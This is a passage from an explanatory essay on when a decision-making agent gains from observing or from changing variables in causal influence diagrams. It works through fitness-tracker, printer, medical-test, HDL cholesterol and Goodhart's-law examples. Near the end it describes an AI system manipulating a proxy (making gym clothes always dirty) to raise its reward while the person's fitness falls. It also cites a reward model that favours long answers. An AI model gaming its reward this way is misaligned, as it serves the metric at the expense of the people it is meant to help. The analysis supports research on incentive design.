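An agent can thus want to change a variable either to control the outcome or to get better information. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of intervention incentive *direct*. It comes from a path that avoids the decision, even if the path runs through many other variables. They call the second kind *indirect* because it comes from a path through the decision.

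The system has a direct incentive to change the person's activity. Its incentives to change the step count and the firmware are indirect, because better firmware improves fitness only if the system acts on the more accurate reading. For example, suppose the system always recommends high calories, which earns 1.0. Perfecting the step count then gains nothing, but making the person always active still gains 1.0.

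One variable can create both incentives. If the good firmware also reminded people to go for a walk, the diagram would need an arrow from firmware to activity. The system would then want the good version for its effect on activity as well as its accuracy.

Everitt and colleagues' written definition of an indirect incentive also requires a second, non-directed path from X to the utility that is active given everything the agent sees. This condition is too strict for one of their own examples, the designer of the tracker. They call the incentive to improve the designer's abilities indirect, but the system already knows the firmware, and this knowledge blocks any such path. Their proof needs only a directed path that enters the decision through a requisite observation.

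### Information flows both ways, influence only forward

The two graphical tests check for different kinds of path because evidence runs both ways along a causal arrow, while influence runs only forward. Everitt and colleagues give the example of rain and wet ground, each of which is evidence of the other. Rain wets the ground, but hosing the lawn doesn't make it rain. So an observation can be useful because of a path whose arrows point in either direction, while a change can be useful only if the arrows lead from the variable to some utility.

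The step count is useful to see because activity affects it, which makes it evidence of whether the person is active. When the tracker reads "active" without interference, the probability that the person is active rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the system can expect to earn 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. When someone has forced it to read "active", the reading is not evidence of activity, so the probability stays at 0.5 and the system can expect to earn 1.0.

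Shachter and Heckerman make the same point with income tax. If you could choose to pay no tax, your income would stay the same and you would keep more of it. Learning that you will pay no tax is less welcome, because it makes it more likely that you have lost your job.

For a variable with no causes in the diagram, this difference disappears, because finding it at some value and setting it to that value have the same consequences. Let v(x) be the highest expected utility the agent can reach when it knows that X = x. An agent that observes X gets the average of v(x), and an agent that controls X gets the largest v(x). The largest is never below the average, so control is worth at least as much as observation. For activity, v is 2 if the person is active and 1 if not. The average is 1.5 and the largest is 2, so after subtracting V\*, observation is worth 0.2 and control is worth 0.7.

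Any variable worth observing but not worth changing must have causes in the diagram. The fire alarm example is consistent with this. Someone may have tampered with the alarm, and tampering has no causes in that diagram. The agent's expected utility is −20.9 if it observes tampering before both of its decisions and −20.7 if it controls tampering.

A change, unlike an observation, can also help with utility that the agent's decision has no bearing on.

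### What counts as changing a variable

All these values assume that someone could change one variable and affect everything else only through it. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, object to Pearl's use of such interventions as a basic notion. Suppose you want to know whether wealth makes a man happy, and you can give him a large sum of money that he will know is stolen. This is an intervention on his wealth only if he doesn't care where money comes from. If he does, it also affects his happiness directly. So you need to know something about the causes of happiness before you can tell whether you have intervened on wealth alone. An account that defines causes by interventions is therefore partly circular.

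Some variables can be changed in several ways that have different effects. Heckerman and Shachter ask whether gender causes breast cancer. The answer could reasonably be yes if gender is changed through a person's chromosomes at conception, and no if it is changed by an operation at birth. In other cases, two interventions cannot be done at the same time. In a gas cylinder with a movable top, placing weights on the top sets the pressure, which then determines the volume, while fixing the top in place sets the volume, which then determines the pressure.

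Their alternative draws every intervention under consideration as a decision node and defines causes relative to those decisions. A set of variables is a cause of Y if the decisions can't change Y without changing something in the set, and no variable in the set is superfluous. For example, a doctor's recommendation affects whether a patient is cured only by affecting whether the patient takes the drug, so taking the drug is a cause of the cure relative to that decision. Under this approach, controlling a variable means deciding which rule it follows.

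Their later paper illustrates the danger of side effects with W. W. Jacobs's 1902 story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. The value of controlling wealth would have been a poor guide to the value of that wish. Similarly, the 0.7 for physical activity is the most that any method can be worth if it works only by changing activity. A training programme that also reduced people's sleep could have negative value, and one that also improved their diet could be worth more than 0.7.

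If every arrow in the diagram is causal, an analyst can assess the value of controlling any variable without first adding a decision node for it, though Everitt and colleagues accept that explicit decision nodes may have some advantages. Heckerman and Shachter use a weaker definition of a causal diagram, which constrains only what happens downstream of the decisions. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that diagrams that are causal only in this weaker sense can give the wrong value of control.

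Suppose people always eat what the calorie system recommends, so that the true arrows are recommendation → meals → fitness. Someone could instead draw one arrow from the recommendation to meals and another from the recommendation to fitness. This diagram predicts the right outcome for every recommendation and meets the weaker condition, but it implies that changing the meals would not affect fitness.

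An analyst who followed Heckerman and Shachter's method in full would catch this mistake. Once the diagram has a decision node for changing the meals, it is clear that fitness depends on that decision, and the analyst has to draw the missing arrow. The two approaches therefore agree when every variable has its own intervention node. The part of the objection that still holds is that someone has to say what the intervention would be. This is easy for the firmware, where it means installing the good version, but not for gender, whose value of control has no definite meaning until someone specifies the change.

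## Variables worth changing but not observing

An agent gains nothing from observing a variable if the same policy is best whatever the variable's value. That policy may still do better under some values than under others, in which case the agent would gain from having the variable changed.

Everitt and colleagues wanted their two tests to show which sources of information and which points of influence need extra protection. If a variable is worth changing but not observing, hiding it from the agent achieves nothing, but protecting it from interference may be very important.

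### A later observation makes the variable redundant

Suppose a printer is either working (1) or broken (0). Its state on Monday, S₁, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its state on Tuesday, S₂, is the same as on Monday with probability 0.8. The agent sees S₂ and then either waits, which leaves the state unchanged, or repairs the printer, which leaves it working with probability 0.6 whether it was working or broken before. The reward is the state on Wednesday, S₃.

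If the printer works on Tuesday, the agent waits and earns 1. If it is broken, the agent repairs it and earns 0.6 on average. So

V\* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

If the agent also had a record of Monday's state, it would act the same way, because Wednesday's state depends only on Tuesday's state and the agent's action. Seeing S₁ therefore adds 0. But if someone had made sure that the printer was working on Monday, it would work on Tuesday with probability 0.8, and the agent would earn 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. Setting S₁ to 1 therefore adds 0.12, though the agent can't bring about this gain itself because Monday is over by the time it acts.

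Each step back in time multiplies the gain from changing a state by 0.6. Setting S₂ to 1 adds 0.2, setting S₁ to 1 adds 0.12, and setting Sunday's state to 1 would add 0.072 if Sunday led to Monday by the same rule. Seeing an earlier state adds 0, however far back it is.

This depends on the agent seeing S₂. An agent that sees neither S₁ nor S₂ always repairs and earns 0.6. An agent that sees only S₁ waits after a working Monday, earning 0.8, and repairs after a broken one, earning 0.6. It averages 0.7, so seeing S₁ adds 0.1.

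Seeing S₁ can also have value when the agent sees S₂ but doesn't know the transition rule. Suppose repair now costs 0.4 and two rules are equally likely. Either S₂ is random and repair always works, or S₂ always equals S₁ and repair never works. An agent that sees only S₂ waits if the printer works, and earns 1. If the printer is broken, the agent tries to repair it, which succeeds with probability one half and earns 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

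Now let the agent see S₁ as well:

- If the printer worked on Monday and is broken on Tuesday, its state has changed, so this must be the world in which repair works. The agent repairs and earns 0.6. This happens with probability 1/8.
- If the printer was broken on both days, the probability that repair works falls to 1/3. Repair would earn 1/3 − 0.4, which is negative, so the agent waits and earns 0. This happens with probability 3/8.

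The total is 0.5 + 1/8 × 0.6 = 0.575, so seeing S₁ adds 0.025. The gain comes through the path S₁ → S₂ ← Θ → S₃, where Θ is the unknown rule and S₂ is an observed collider. An agent that knew the rule would earn 0.65 and would again gain nothing from seeing S₁.

The path exists only because the same hidden variable affects both steps. If the agent could learn nothing about repairs from the rule for Monday night, the modeller would draw two separate hidden variables, and Monday's state would be redundant even though the agent knew neither rule.

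### The designer of the fitness tracker

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the same redundancy by adding the tracker's designer to the diagram, with an arrow from the designer's skill to the firmware. The calorie system already observes the firmware, so observing the designer's skill wouldn't help it, but a better designer could have produced a better tracker.

Suppose skilled designers always produce good firmware, unskilled ones always produce bad firmware, and half of all designers are skilled. Seeing the designer's skill is worth 0 to the agent, while making every designer skilled is worth 0.1, because the firmware is then always good.

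With these numbers, the firmware version isn't worth seeing either. If the bad firmware's accuracy were 0.3 instead of 0.7, knowing the version would be worth 0.2. Skill reveals the version, so seeing skill would also be worth 0.2 to a system that couldn't see the firmware, but it would add nothing for a system that already sees the version. Improving the designer's skill would still add 0.1.

The link from skill to firmware doesn't have to be exact. If skilled designers produced good firmware nine times in ten and unskilled ones one time in ten, then with the original accuracies, seeing skill would still add 0 and making every designer skilled would add 0.08. Skill would no longer be redundant if it were linked to the wearer's activity by a route that bypasses the firmware. For example, if skilled designers mostly worked for brands that active people buy, a designer's skill would be evidence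 about the wearer's activity that the firmware version doesn't supply.

### The decision can't affect the utility

A family has booked a picnic for Saturday and can't move it. Their only remaining choice is whether to take the train, which lowers their utility by 2 units, or the car, which lowers it by 3. The picnic is worth 10 if it stays dry and 4 if it rains, and the probability of rain is 0.3.

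The family takes the train and expects a payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 6.2. A perfect weather forecast adds nothing, because the train is cheaper in any weather. If they could prevent the rain, they would get 10 − 2 = 8, so controlling the weather is worth 1.8.

The utility is a sum, a(rain) + b(transport), so the transport that makes b largest is best for every value of a. On the graph, rain has an arrow to enjoyment of the picnic, and the choice of transport has an arrow only to the cost of travel. Enjoyment isn't downstream of the decision, so the test rules out an incentive to observe rain. A forecast would become useful if the family could still decide to bring a tent, or if rain slowed traffic enough to change the best choice of transport.

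The test gives this answer only if the modeller draws two utility nodes. A diagram with a single node for how well Saturday goes, with arrows from both rain and transport, would also be accurate. But it would not show that the two parts add up, and some other model with the same graph would make rain worth observing.

In an ordinary Markov decision process every state brings a reward, so much of an earlier state's value can be of this kind. If the owner earns 1 for each day the printer works, setting S₁ to 1 adds 0.5 on Monday, 0.3 on Tuesday and 0.12 on Wednesday, for a total of 0.92. Tuesday's decision can affect only Wednesday's reward, so the other 0.8 comes from rewards the decision could not change. Seeing S₁ still adds no value.

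### The agent already knows the starting state

Every game of chess starts from the same position, so a player learns nothing by inspecting the board before the first move. The player would still do better with an extra queen.

The printer example shows the same pattern if the printer is always broken on Monday. The agent then earns 0.68, or 0.92 if someone sets Monday's state, S₁, to 1. Setting S₁ to 1 therefore adds 0.24, while observing it adds nothing. Observing S₁ still adds nothing if the agent can't see Tuesday's state, S₂, and setting S₁ to 1 then adds 0.2.

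The following table shows how the two values depend on the agent's uncertainty when it can't see S₂.

| Probability that S₁ = 1 | V\* without seeing S₁ | Gain from seeing S₁ | Gain from setting S₁ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Seeing S₁ is worth most at 2/3, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between waiting and repairing, and is worth nothing at either end. The gain from setting S₁ to 1 disappears only when S₁ would have been 1 anyway.

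An agent can be certain of a variable without having an information link from it. If S₁ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the agent sees it, the observation is worth 0.1, because the agent would lose that much without the link. If S₁ is always 0, the agent loses nothing when the link is deleted.

### No result would change the choice

Even when an agent is quite uncertain about a variable that is informative about the utility, what it learns by observing the variable may never be enough to change its decision. Medicine has a standard way to calculate when this happens.

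Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the calculation, which goes back to a 1975 article by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, meaning the utility with treatment minus the utility without it. Let H be the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it, meaning the utility without treatment minus the utility with it. Then

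expected utility of treating − expected utility of not treating = p × B − (1 − p) × H.

This is zero when p × B = (1 − p) × H, which gives the treatment threshold

p\* = H / (B + H).

The doctor should treat if p is above the threshold p\* and not if it is below. If the benefit is four times the harm, p\* is 20%.

Suppose a patient has the disease with probability 70%, and a free and harmless test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. A positive result raises the probability to 87.5% and a negative result lowers it to 25%. Both are above 20%, so the doctor treats the patient either way and the test result is worth nothing. But the test would be worth changing. If H = 1, making it perfectly accurate would spare the healthy 30% of such patients a harm of 1 each, a gain of 0.3 per patient.

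*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses two further thresholds to identify the patients for whom the existing test is useful. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. With the numbers above, these thresholds are 1/13 (about 8%) and 7/11 (about 64%). At 8%, a positive result is just enough to raise the probability to 20%, and at 64%, a negative result is just enough to lower it to 20%. The method also accounts for the test's risks, which narrow the range in which testing makes sense.

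### Testing for a tendency to form blood clots

Thrombophilia is a tendency to form blood clots in the veins, and doctors often test for it after a patient has had a clot. Blood thinners prevent further clots but cause bleeding. Djulbegovic and colleagues take their figures from a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. Over 6 to 12 months, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug caused bleeding in an additional 4.8% of patients.

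In this case the doctor already knows that the patient is prone to clots but is uncertain about M, the risk of another clot without treatment. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, treatment is worthwhile when 0.812 × M is greater than 0.048, or when M is above 5.9%. Most patients regard a bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%.

Factor V Leiden, a mutation that makes one of the clotting proteins resistant to breakdown, is the most common inherited thrombophilia in people of European descent. Iftekhar, Ware and colleagues (2026), in *Thrombophilia Testing After VTE and in Related Clinical Contexts*, cite a study of families in which 0.28% of carriers without symptoms had a clot each year, compared with 0.09% of relatives without the mutation. Carriers' risk is about three times as high, but both figures are far below the threshold at which a doctor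 would prescribe long-term treatment. Removing the mutation, if it were possible, would prevent about 2 clots a year for every 1,000 carriers.

Patients who have already had a clot can be above the threshold. *Risk of First Venous Thrombosis by Comparing Different Thrombin Generation Assay Conditions* reports a follow-up study in which clots recurred in 35% of patients with thrombophilia and 30% of patients without it. That study followed patients for much longer than the drug trial did, so the 5.9% threshold doesn't apply directly. But a thrombophilia test could change the decision only if the threshold for the longer period were between 30% and 35%. If the drug still prevented 81.2% of clots, its additional bleeding risk over that period would have to be about 24% to 28%. For patients outside that range, knowing about the thrombophilia has no value for this decision.

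Curing the thrombophilia could still help. If thrombophilia caused the whole difference between 35% and 30%, a cure would prevent about 1 clot for every 100 patients with thrombophilia who take the drug. This estimate is uncertain because the difference in the follow-up study was small enough to be due to chance.

Middeldorp, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2023), in *American Society of Hematology 2023 guidelines for management of venous thromboembolism*, say it is controversial whether testing helps guide treatment. Their guideline, as Iftekhar and colleagues summarise it, closely follows the logic of the thresholds. It suggests not testing after a clot with no apparent trigger, because most of these patients would continue treatment whatever the result. It also suggests not testing after a clot brought on by surgery, because those patients would stop treatment whatever the result. It supports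 testing some patients in between, such as those whose clot was associated with hormones, because the result could decide whether they continue treatment.

A doctor could base the decision on the test in every case. Slides from the American Society of Hematology estimate what would happen if patients whose clot had no apparent trigger stopped treatment whenever they tested negative. Of every 1,000 patients, 620 fewer would take the drug indefinitely, and there would be 42 more recurrences. That is almost 7 more clots for every 100 patients who stop, so stopping benefits them only if continued treatment would have done more harm than those clots. The society rates the certainty of the evidence as low, and no study has directly compared the two strategies.

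An observation may be worthless for one decision but valuable for another. Iftekhar and colleagues make an exception for antiphospholipid syndrome, an acquired autoimmune form of thrombophilia, because it can affect both which drug a doctor should prescribe and how long the patient should take it.

### What the graph can reveal

The graph alone shows that Monday's state, the designer's skill and the rain at the picnic aren't worth observing, but it can't show this for a known starting state or a test whose results never cross a threshold.

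| Why seeing the variable adds nothing | Example | Gain from changing it | Does the graph reveal that seeing it adds nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later observation makes it redundant | Monday's state, with S₂ seen | 0.12 | yes |
| A later observation makes it redundant | tracker designer | 0.1 | yes |
| The decision can't affect the utility | rain at the picnic | 1.8 | yes, if the utilities are separate nodes |
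| The agent already knows its value | printer always broken on Monday, S₂ hidden | 0.2 | no |
| No result would change the choice | medical test at a 70% probability of disease | 0.3 | no |

If the graph permits an incentive to change X but rules out one to observe it, then either observing X is redundant or X influences a utility the decision can't affect. Because the graph permits an incentive to change X, the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node. If that path runs through the decision or ends at a utility the decision can affect, the agent must already see a later variable on the path, because X would otherwise pass the test for observation incentives. Any other path avoids the decision and ends at a utility the decision can't affect.

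Observing S₁ is worthless in any model with this graph, but changing S₁ may be worthless too. For instance, if Tuesday's state were independent of Monday's, setting S₁ would add nothing to Wednesday's reward.

When the value of seeing a variable is zero only for certain numbers, some zeros withstand larger changes in those numbers than others. A zero that depends on certainty about the starting state can disappear with a little doubt. If the agent can't see S₂ and there is a 1% chance that the printer was working on Monday, seeing S₁ is worth 0.002. A zero that depends on a decision threshold can withstand much larger changes. Suppose the agent has a sensor for Tuesday's state that is right 90% of the time. After a reading of "working", the probability that the printer works is 97% if it worked on Monday and 69% if it didn't. Both are above the 60% that repair offers, so the agent waits in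 either case. After a reading of "broken", it repairs in either case, so seeing S₁ adds nothing. The same holds for any accuracy above 6/7, or about 86%. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, the probability after a "working" reading is 50% when the printer was broken on Monday, so the agent repairs instead of waiting, and seeing S₁ is worth 0.016.

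## Variables worth observing but not changing

Everitt and colleagues use dirty gym clothes as an example of a variable that an agent would like to see but has no reason to change. Exercise makes the clothes dirty, but dirtying them does not increase exercise. They draw an arrow from physical activity to the clothes and no arrow from the clothes to anything else. The clothes can show activity that the step count misses, for instance if the person takes the tracker off at the gym.

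Suppose the clothes match the person's activity 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the tracker's. The calorie recommender earns 1.3 without seeing the clothes. If it could see them, it could follow them and earn 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, a gain of 0.1. Combining them with the step count wouldn't raise this further, because the clothes are more reliable than the tracker when the firmware is bad and equally reliable when it is good. When the two disagree, the system therefore never does better by following the tracker.

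Changing them adds 0, because washing them, muddying them or making them match the person's activity perfectly would affect neither the person's fitness nor the system's recommendation.

### The cause behind the proxy

The clothes are a *proxy*, a variable that carries information about another one the agent cares about but can't see. They are useful because they are an effect of activity. Other proxies, such as a barometer's needle, are useful because they share a cause with something that matters to the agent, such as a storm.

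Suppose a sailor gains 1 by sailing in good weather, loses 2 by sailing in a storm and gets 0 by staying at home. With the probabilities given earlier, storms come on 20% of all days, 75% of days with low pressure and 6.25% of other days. A sailor without a barometer always sails and earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. A sailor with a barometer stays at home when it reads "low", sails on the other 80% of days and earns 0.8 × (0.9375 − 0.125) = 0.65 on average. Seeing the needle is therefore worth 0.25 to the sailor, but moving it would not prevent storms.

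A proxy can also help the agent interpret something else it sees. If the firmware version is worth knowing but the calorie system can't see it, a sticker on the tracker that names the version is just as useful to observe. Changing the sticker would not improve the tracker.

In each example, the path from the proxy to the utility first goes backward along an arrow, to the proxy's cause. The same is true of every variable for which the graph permits an observation incentive but not an intervention incentive. If an active path left the variable along a forward arrow, it would either continue forward to a utility node or meet a collider that the agent observes, directly or through an effect. The graph would then permit an intervention incentive, because changing the variable could change the utility in the first case and the value of a requisite observation in the second.

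### Once the agent sees the proxy

Giving the calorie system access to the clothes adds an information link to the diagram. Because that link is also a causal arrow, a directed path then runs from clothes to calories to fitness. Making the clothes a perfect sign of activity would raise the system's earnings from 1.4 to 1.5. Making them always dirty would leave the system with only the step count and lower its earnings to 1.3.

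| | V\* | Making the clothes a perfect sign | Forcing the clothes to be dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes unseen | 1.3 | no change | no change |
| Clothes seen | 1.4 | gains 0.1 | loses 0.1 |

The same thing happens with any proxy. If the agent sees the proxy and the graph allows that observation to matter, the proxy's information link stays in the reduced graph and leads through the decision to a utility node. So the graph can rule out an intervention incentive only for proxies when the agent sees neither them nor their effects. If a washing machine reported heavily soiled loads to the calorie system, the clothes would be worth intervening on even if the system never saw them directly.

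A proxy that the agent sees may not be worth changing if it is already accurate enough. The sailor's barometer shows the air pressure exactly, and air pressure is its only cause in the diagram, so changing how the needle responds could not give the sailor more information. Seeing the barometer is worth 0.25 and changing it is worth 0. An inaccurate barometer would be worth repairing. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues say that Mr Jones might value control of the weather forecast because he could make it more accurate.

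The value of do is zero for any proxy that affects utility only through the agent's decision, as it was for the step count.

The figures for the clothes assume that the system is informed of the change and adjusts its policy. If someone secretly dirtied the clothes every day and the system kept basing its recommendations on them, it would always recommend high calories and earn 1.0, a loss of 0.4 rather than 0.1.

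### HDL cholesterol as a sign of heart disease

High-density lipoproteins (HDL) are particles that carry cholesterol in the blood, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, estimated that the odds of a heart attack are 38% lower for each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol, so measuring it helps predict a patient's risk. But HDL cholesterol might itself protect the arteries or only be a sign of something else that does, and observational data fit both causal diagrams.

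The drug dalcetrapib allowed a fairly direct test because it raises HDL cholesterol and has almost no effect on low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which promotes heart disease. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues reported the dal-OUTCOMES trial in *Effects of dalcetrapib in patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome* (2012). The trial compared the drug with a placebo in 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. The main outcome combined death from coronary heart disease, non-fatal heart attack, stroke caused by a blocked artery, unstable angina and cardiac arrest with resuscitation.

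According to the review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, HDL cholesterol rose by 31–40% on dalcetrapib and by 4–11% on placebo. The main outcome occurred in 8.3% of patients on dalcetrapib and 8.0% on placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' event rates, was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.16. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a median of 31 months, because it had little chance of showing a benefit.

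Voight and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.14 mmol/L of HDL cholesterol is associated with 13% lower odds of a heart attack. In the trial, dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 0.3 mmol/L more than placebo did. If the whole association were causal, then by a rough calculation the drug should have reduced heart attacks by about a quarter, which is far from the trial's result.

The trial was not a perfect test of changing HDL cholesterol alone, because dalcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 0.6 mm Hg and slightly raised C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Another limitation, noted in *Residual macrovascular risk in 2013*, is that among patients on placebo, HDL cholesterol at the start of the trial didn't predict who would have a cardiovascular event. It may not have been a useful proxy in these patients, so the result is weaker evidence about people in whom it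 is one.

Evacetrapib, a second drug of the same type, also failed. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* reports that it raised HDL cholesterol by 133%, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. The article attributes any benefit from these drugs to their lowering of apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and related particles.

### The genetic evidence and later dissent

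Genes provide another way to tell whether a variable causes an outcome or only predicts it. Chance determines which version of a gene a child inherits, much as it determines which group a patient joins in a randomised trial. If a variant raises HDL cholesterol and does nothing else that affects heart attack risk, carriers should have fewer heart attacks only if HDL cholesterol is protective. Epidemiologists call this method Mendelian randomisation.

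Voight and colleagues studied a variant of the gene LIPG that about 2.6% of people carry. Carriers had 0.14 mmol/L more HDL cholesterol and similar levels of other risk factors, so their odds of a heart attack should have been 13% lower. In data from 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. A score built from 14 other variants gave an odds ratio of 0.93 for each standard deviation of HDL cholesterol, compared with 0.62 in observational data. They checked the method with a similar score for LDL cholesterol, which agreed with the observational evidence that LDL cholesterol raises risk.

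Some genetic mechanisms that raise HDL cholesterol don't seem to lower the risk of a heart attack, but this doesn't rule out a protective effect. Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, used 185 genetic variants, many of which affect several blood fats at once. After adjusting for this overlap, they found that HDL cholesterol may be protective.

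Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, then examined the same LIPG variant in 122,733 cases of coronary artery disease. The odds ratio was 0.90 (confidence interval 0.86 to 0.95), close to the 0.87 that Voight and colleagues had expected and inside the interval they had reported. The earlier study by Voight and colleagues was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

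But Thomas and colleagues found the opposite for variants of two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, which also raise HDL cholesterol but increased the odds of disease by 28% for each standard deviation. The proposed explanation is that HDL cholesterol is a proxy for the removal of cholesterol from cells in the artery wall. The LIPG variant may raise HDL cholesterol along with this removal, while the LCAT and LIPC variants raise HDL cholesterol alone.

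Heckerman and Shachter raised this problem about gender and breast cancer. "Changing HDL cholesterol" can refer to several interventions, which have different effects. The explanation is incomplete, though. If HDL cholesterol were only a sign, variants that raised it without affecting removal should have made no difference to risk. They increased risk, which suggests that they have other effects.

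If removing cholesterol from cells protects the arteries, a drug that increases removal should help. CSL112, an infusion of the main protein in HDL, increased the blood's capacity to do this. But *A narrative review of impacts of apolipoproteins on atherosclerotic coronary plaques* reports that in AEGIS-II, a large trial, four weekly infusions did not lower the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. Later exploratory analyses listed in *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* found fewer recurrent events in the treated group, so the question is still open. Researchers choose such analyses after a trial has missed its main target, which makes them weaker evidence than the planned result.

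Genetic evidence that a variable causes disease doesn't guarantee that a drug targeting it will work either. Genetic studies had long indicated that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes cardiovascular disease. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials* (Campbell, 2026) reports that pelacarsen, a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events in a trial of 8,323 patients. One possible reason is that genes affect lipoprotein(a) levels over a lifetime, while the drug lowered them only during the trial.

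### When reward depends on the proxy

A proxy becomes worth changing for its own sake once the agent's utility depends on it. Suppose the calorie system's developers want to reward physical activity but can't measure it, so they give the system b points whenever the gym clothes are dirty. The diagram now has an arrow from the clothes to a utility node.

The clothes are dirty half the time, so making them always dirty gains the system b/2. If the system sees the clothes, it also loses the 0.1 that their information was worth. It could instead make them a perfect sign of activity, which gains 0.1 and leaves them dirty half the time. The two changes are equally good when b/2 − 0.1 = 0.1, or b = 0.4. The best change makes the clothes more informative if the bonus is smaller than this, and useless as a sign if it is larger. In the second case, the system's total rises while the person's fitness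 score falls from 1.4 to 1.3.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen to a language model. Developers often train language models to score well with a reward model, a second system that predicts how people would rate each answer. Informative answers tend to be longer and better. A reward model may therefore learn to favour length, and selecting for its score would then produce longer answers that are no better. The paper includes this as an illustration and reports no measurements of it.

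Both examples fall under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish several ways in which this happens. Some need no intervention. For example, picking the candidates with the highest test scores also picks those who were lucky on the day, so their ability will be lower than their scores suggest. In a *causal* Goodhart effect, someone intervenes on the system, and the intervention itself breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. It can occur at three places in a diagram:

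| Where the intervention occurs | Example | What happens to the goal | What happens to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a shared cause of goal and metric | persuading everyone to exercise, when the goal is fitness and the metric is dirty clothes | improves | rises, but no longer shows who is active |
| On a variable between goal and metric | shaking the tracker, when the goal is activity and the metric is the distance estimate | no change | rises, but no longer shows activity |
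| On the metric itself | typing in a higher distance estimate | no change | rises, but no longer shows activity |

The first row shows that a relationship can break down without harm. If everyone exercises, the few remaining clean clothes are errors and nobody can learn anything from them, but people are fitter. The harm comes if someone keeps relying on the metric after it has stopped being a guide. If HDL cholesterol is only a sign, raising it with dalcetrapib belongs in the last row.

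Manheim and Garrabrant stress that a causal Goodhart effect can occur even when the agent understands the causal structure correctly. Someone who understands perfectly how wind speeds arise in an area will still change them by building many windmills there. A correct diagram shows which interventions would break the relationship, but an agent whose reward depends on the metric may still make them.

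*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes their categories as useful distinctions that don't fully formalize the problem. It adds that later mathematical work found cases in which optimizing a metric does no damage. Whether optimizing does damage depends on how common extreme values are in the goal and in the gap between goal and metric.

### When someone else decides by the proxy

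An agent can also gain from changing a proxy if another party bases a decision on it. An insurer that offers discounts for high step counts gives its customers a reason to attach their trackers to their dogs. A customer's diagram has an arrow from the step count to the discount, so the customer gains by forcing the step count up. The insurer wants the step count left unmanipulated so that it stays informative.

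Manheim and Garrabrant call the results of such incentives cobra effects, after a story about colonial India. The British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models it as a game between a party that sorts people by their features and the people themselves, who can spend money or effort to change those features. It treats these changes as *gaming*, which means gaining an unintended advantage without breaking any rules. Lenders often cite gaming as a reason to keep their credit scoring rules secret. The paper instead looks for rules that stay accurate when people know them.

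But people who respond to a rule aren't always gaming it. A student who expects a test may study for it and learn something. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the distinction with causal diagrams. Let f be the decision rule, x a person's features and Y the quality the decision-maker cares about. Each person picks the change a that maximizes

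f(x + a) − cost of a,

and the improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y before].

A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Read literally, this means a rule encourages gaming even if nobody responds to it. I(f) is also an average, so it can hide that some people improve while others game. Miller and colleagues also define it for individuals, which deals with the second problem.

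The paper's main example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Suppose half of all applicants contribute, and 80% of contributors are skilled, compared with 20% of the others. These figures fit a causal diagram in which skill leads people to contribute just as well as one in which contributing makes them skilled.

Suppose the company announces its rule and every applicant starts to contribute. If skill leads to contributions, the share of skilled applicants stays at 50%, so I(f) = 0 and the applicants are gaming the rule. If contributions lead to skill, the share rises to 80%, so I(f) = 0.3 and the applicants are improving. In both cases, contributions no longer help the company choose among applicants, because every applicant has them.

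"Gaming" and "improvement" are the decision-maker's categories. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the words usually carry a moral judgement too, and they cite an argument that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a system classifies them, even by gaming it.

### A sign can still encourage improvement

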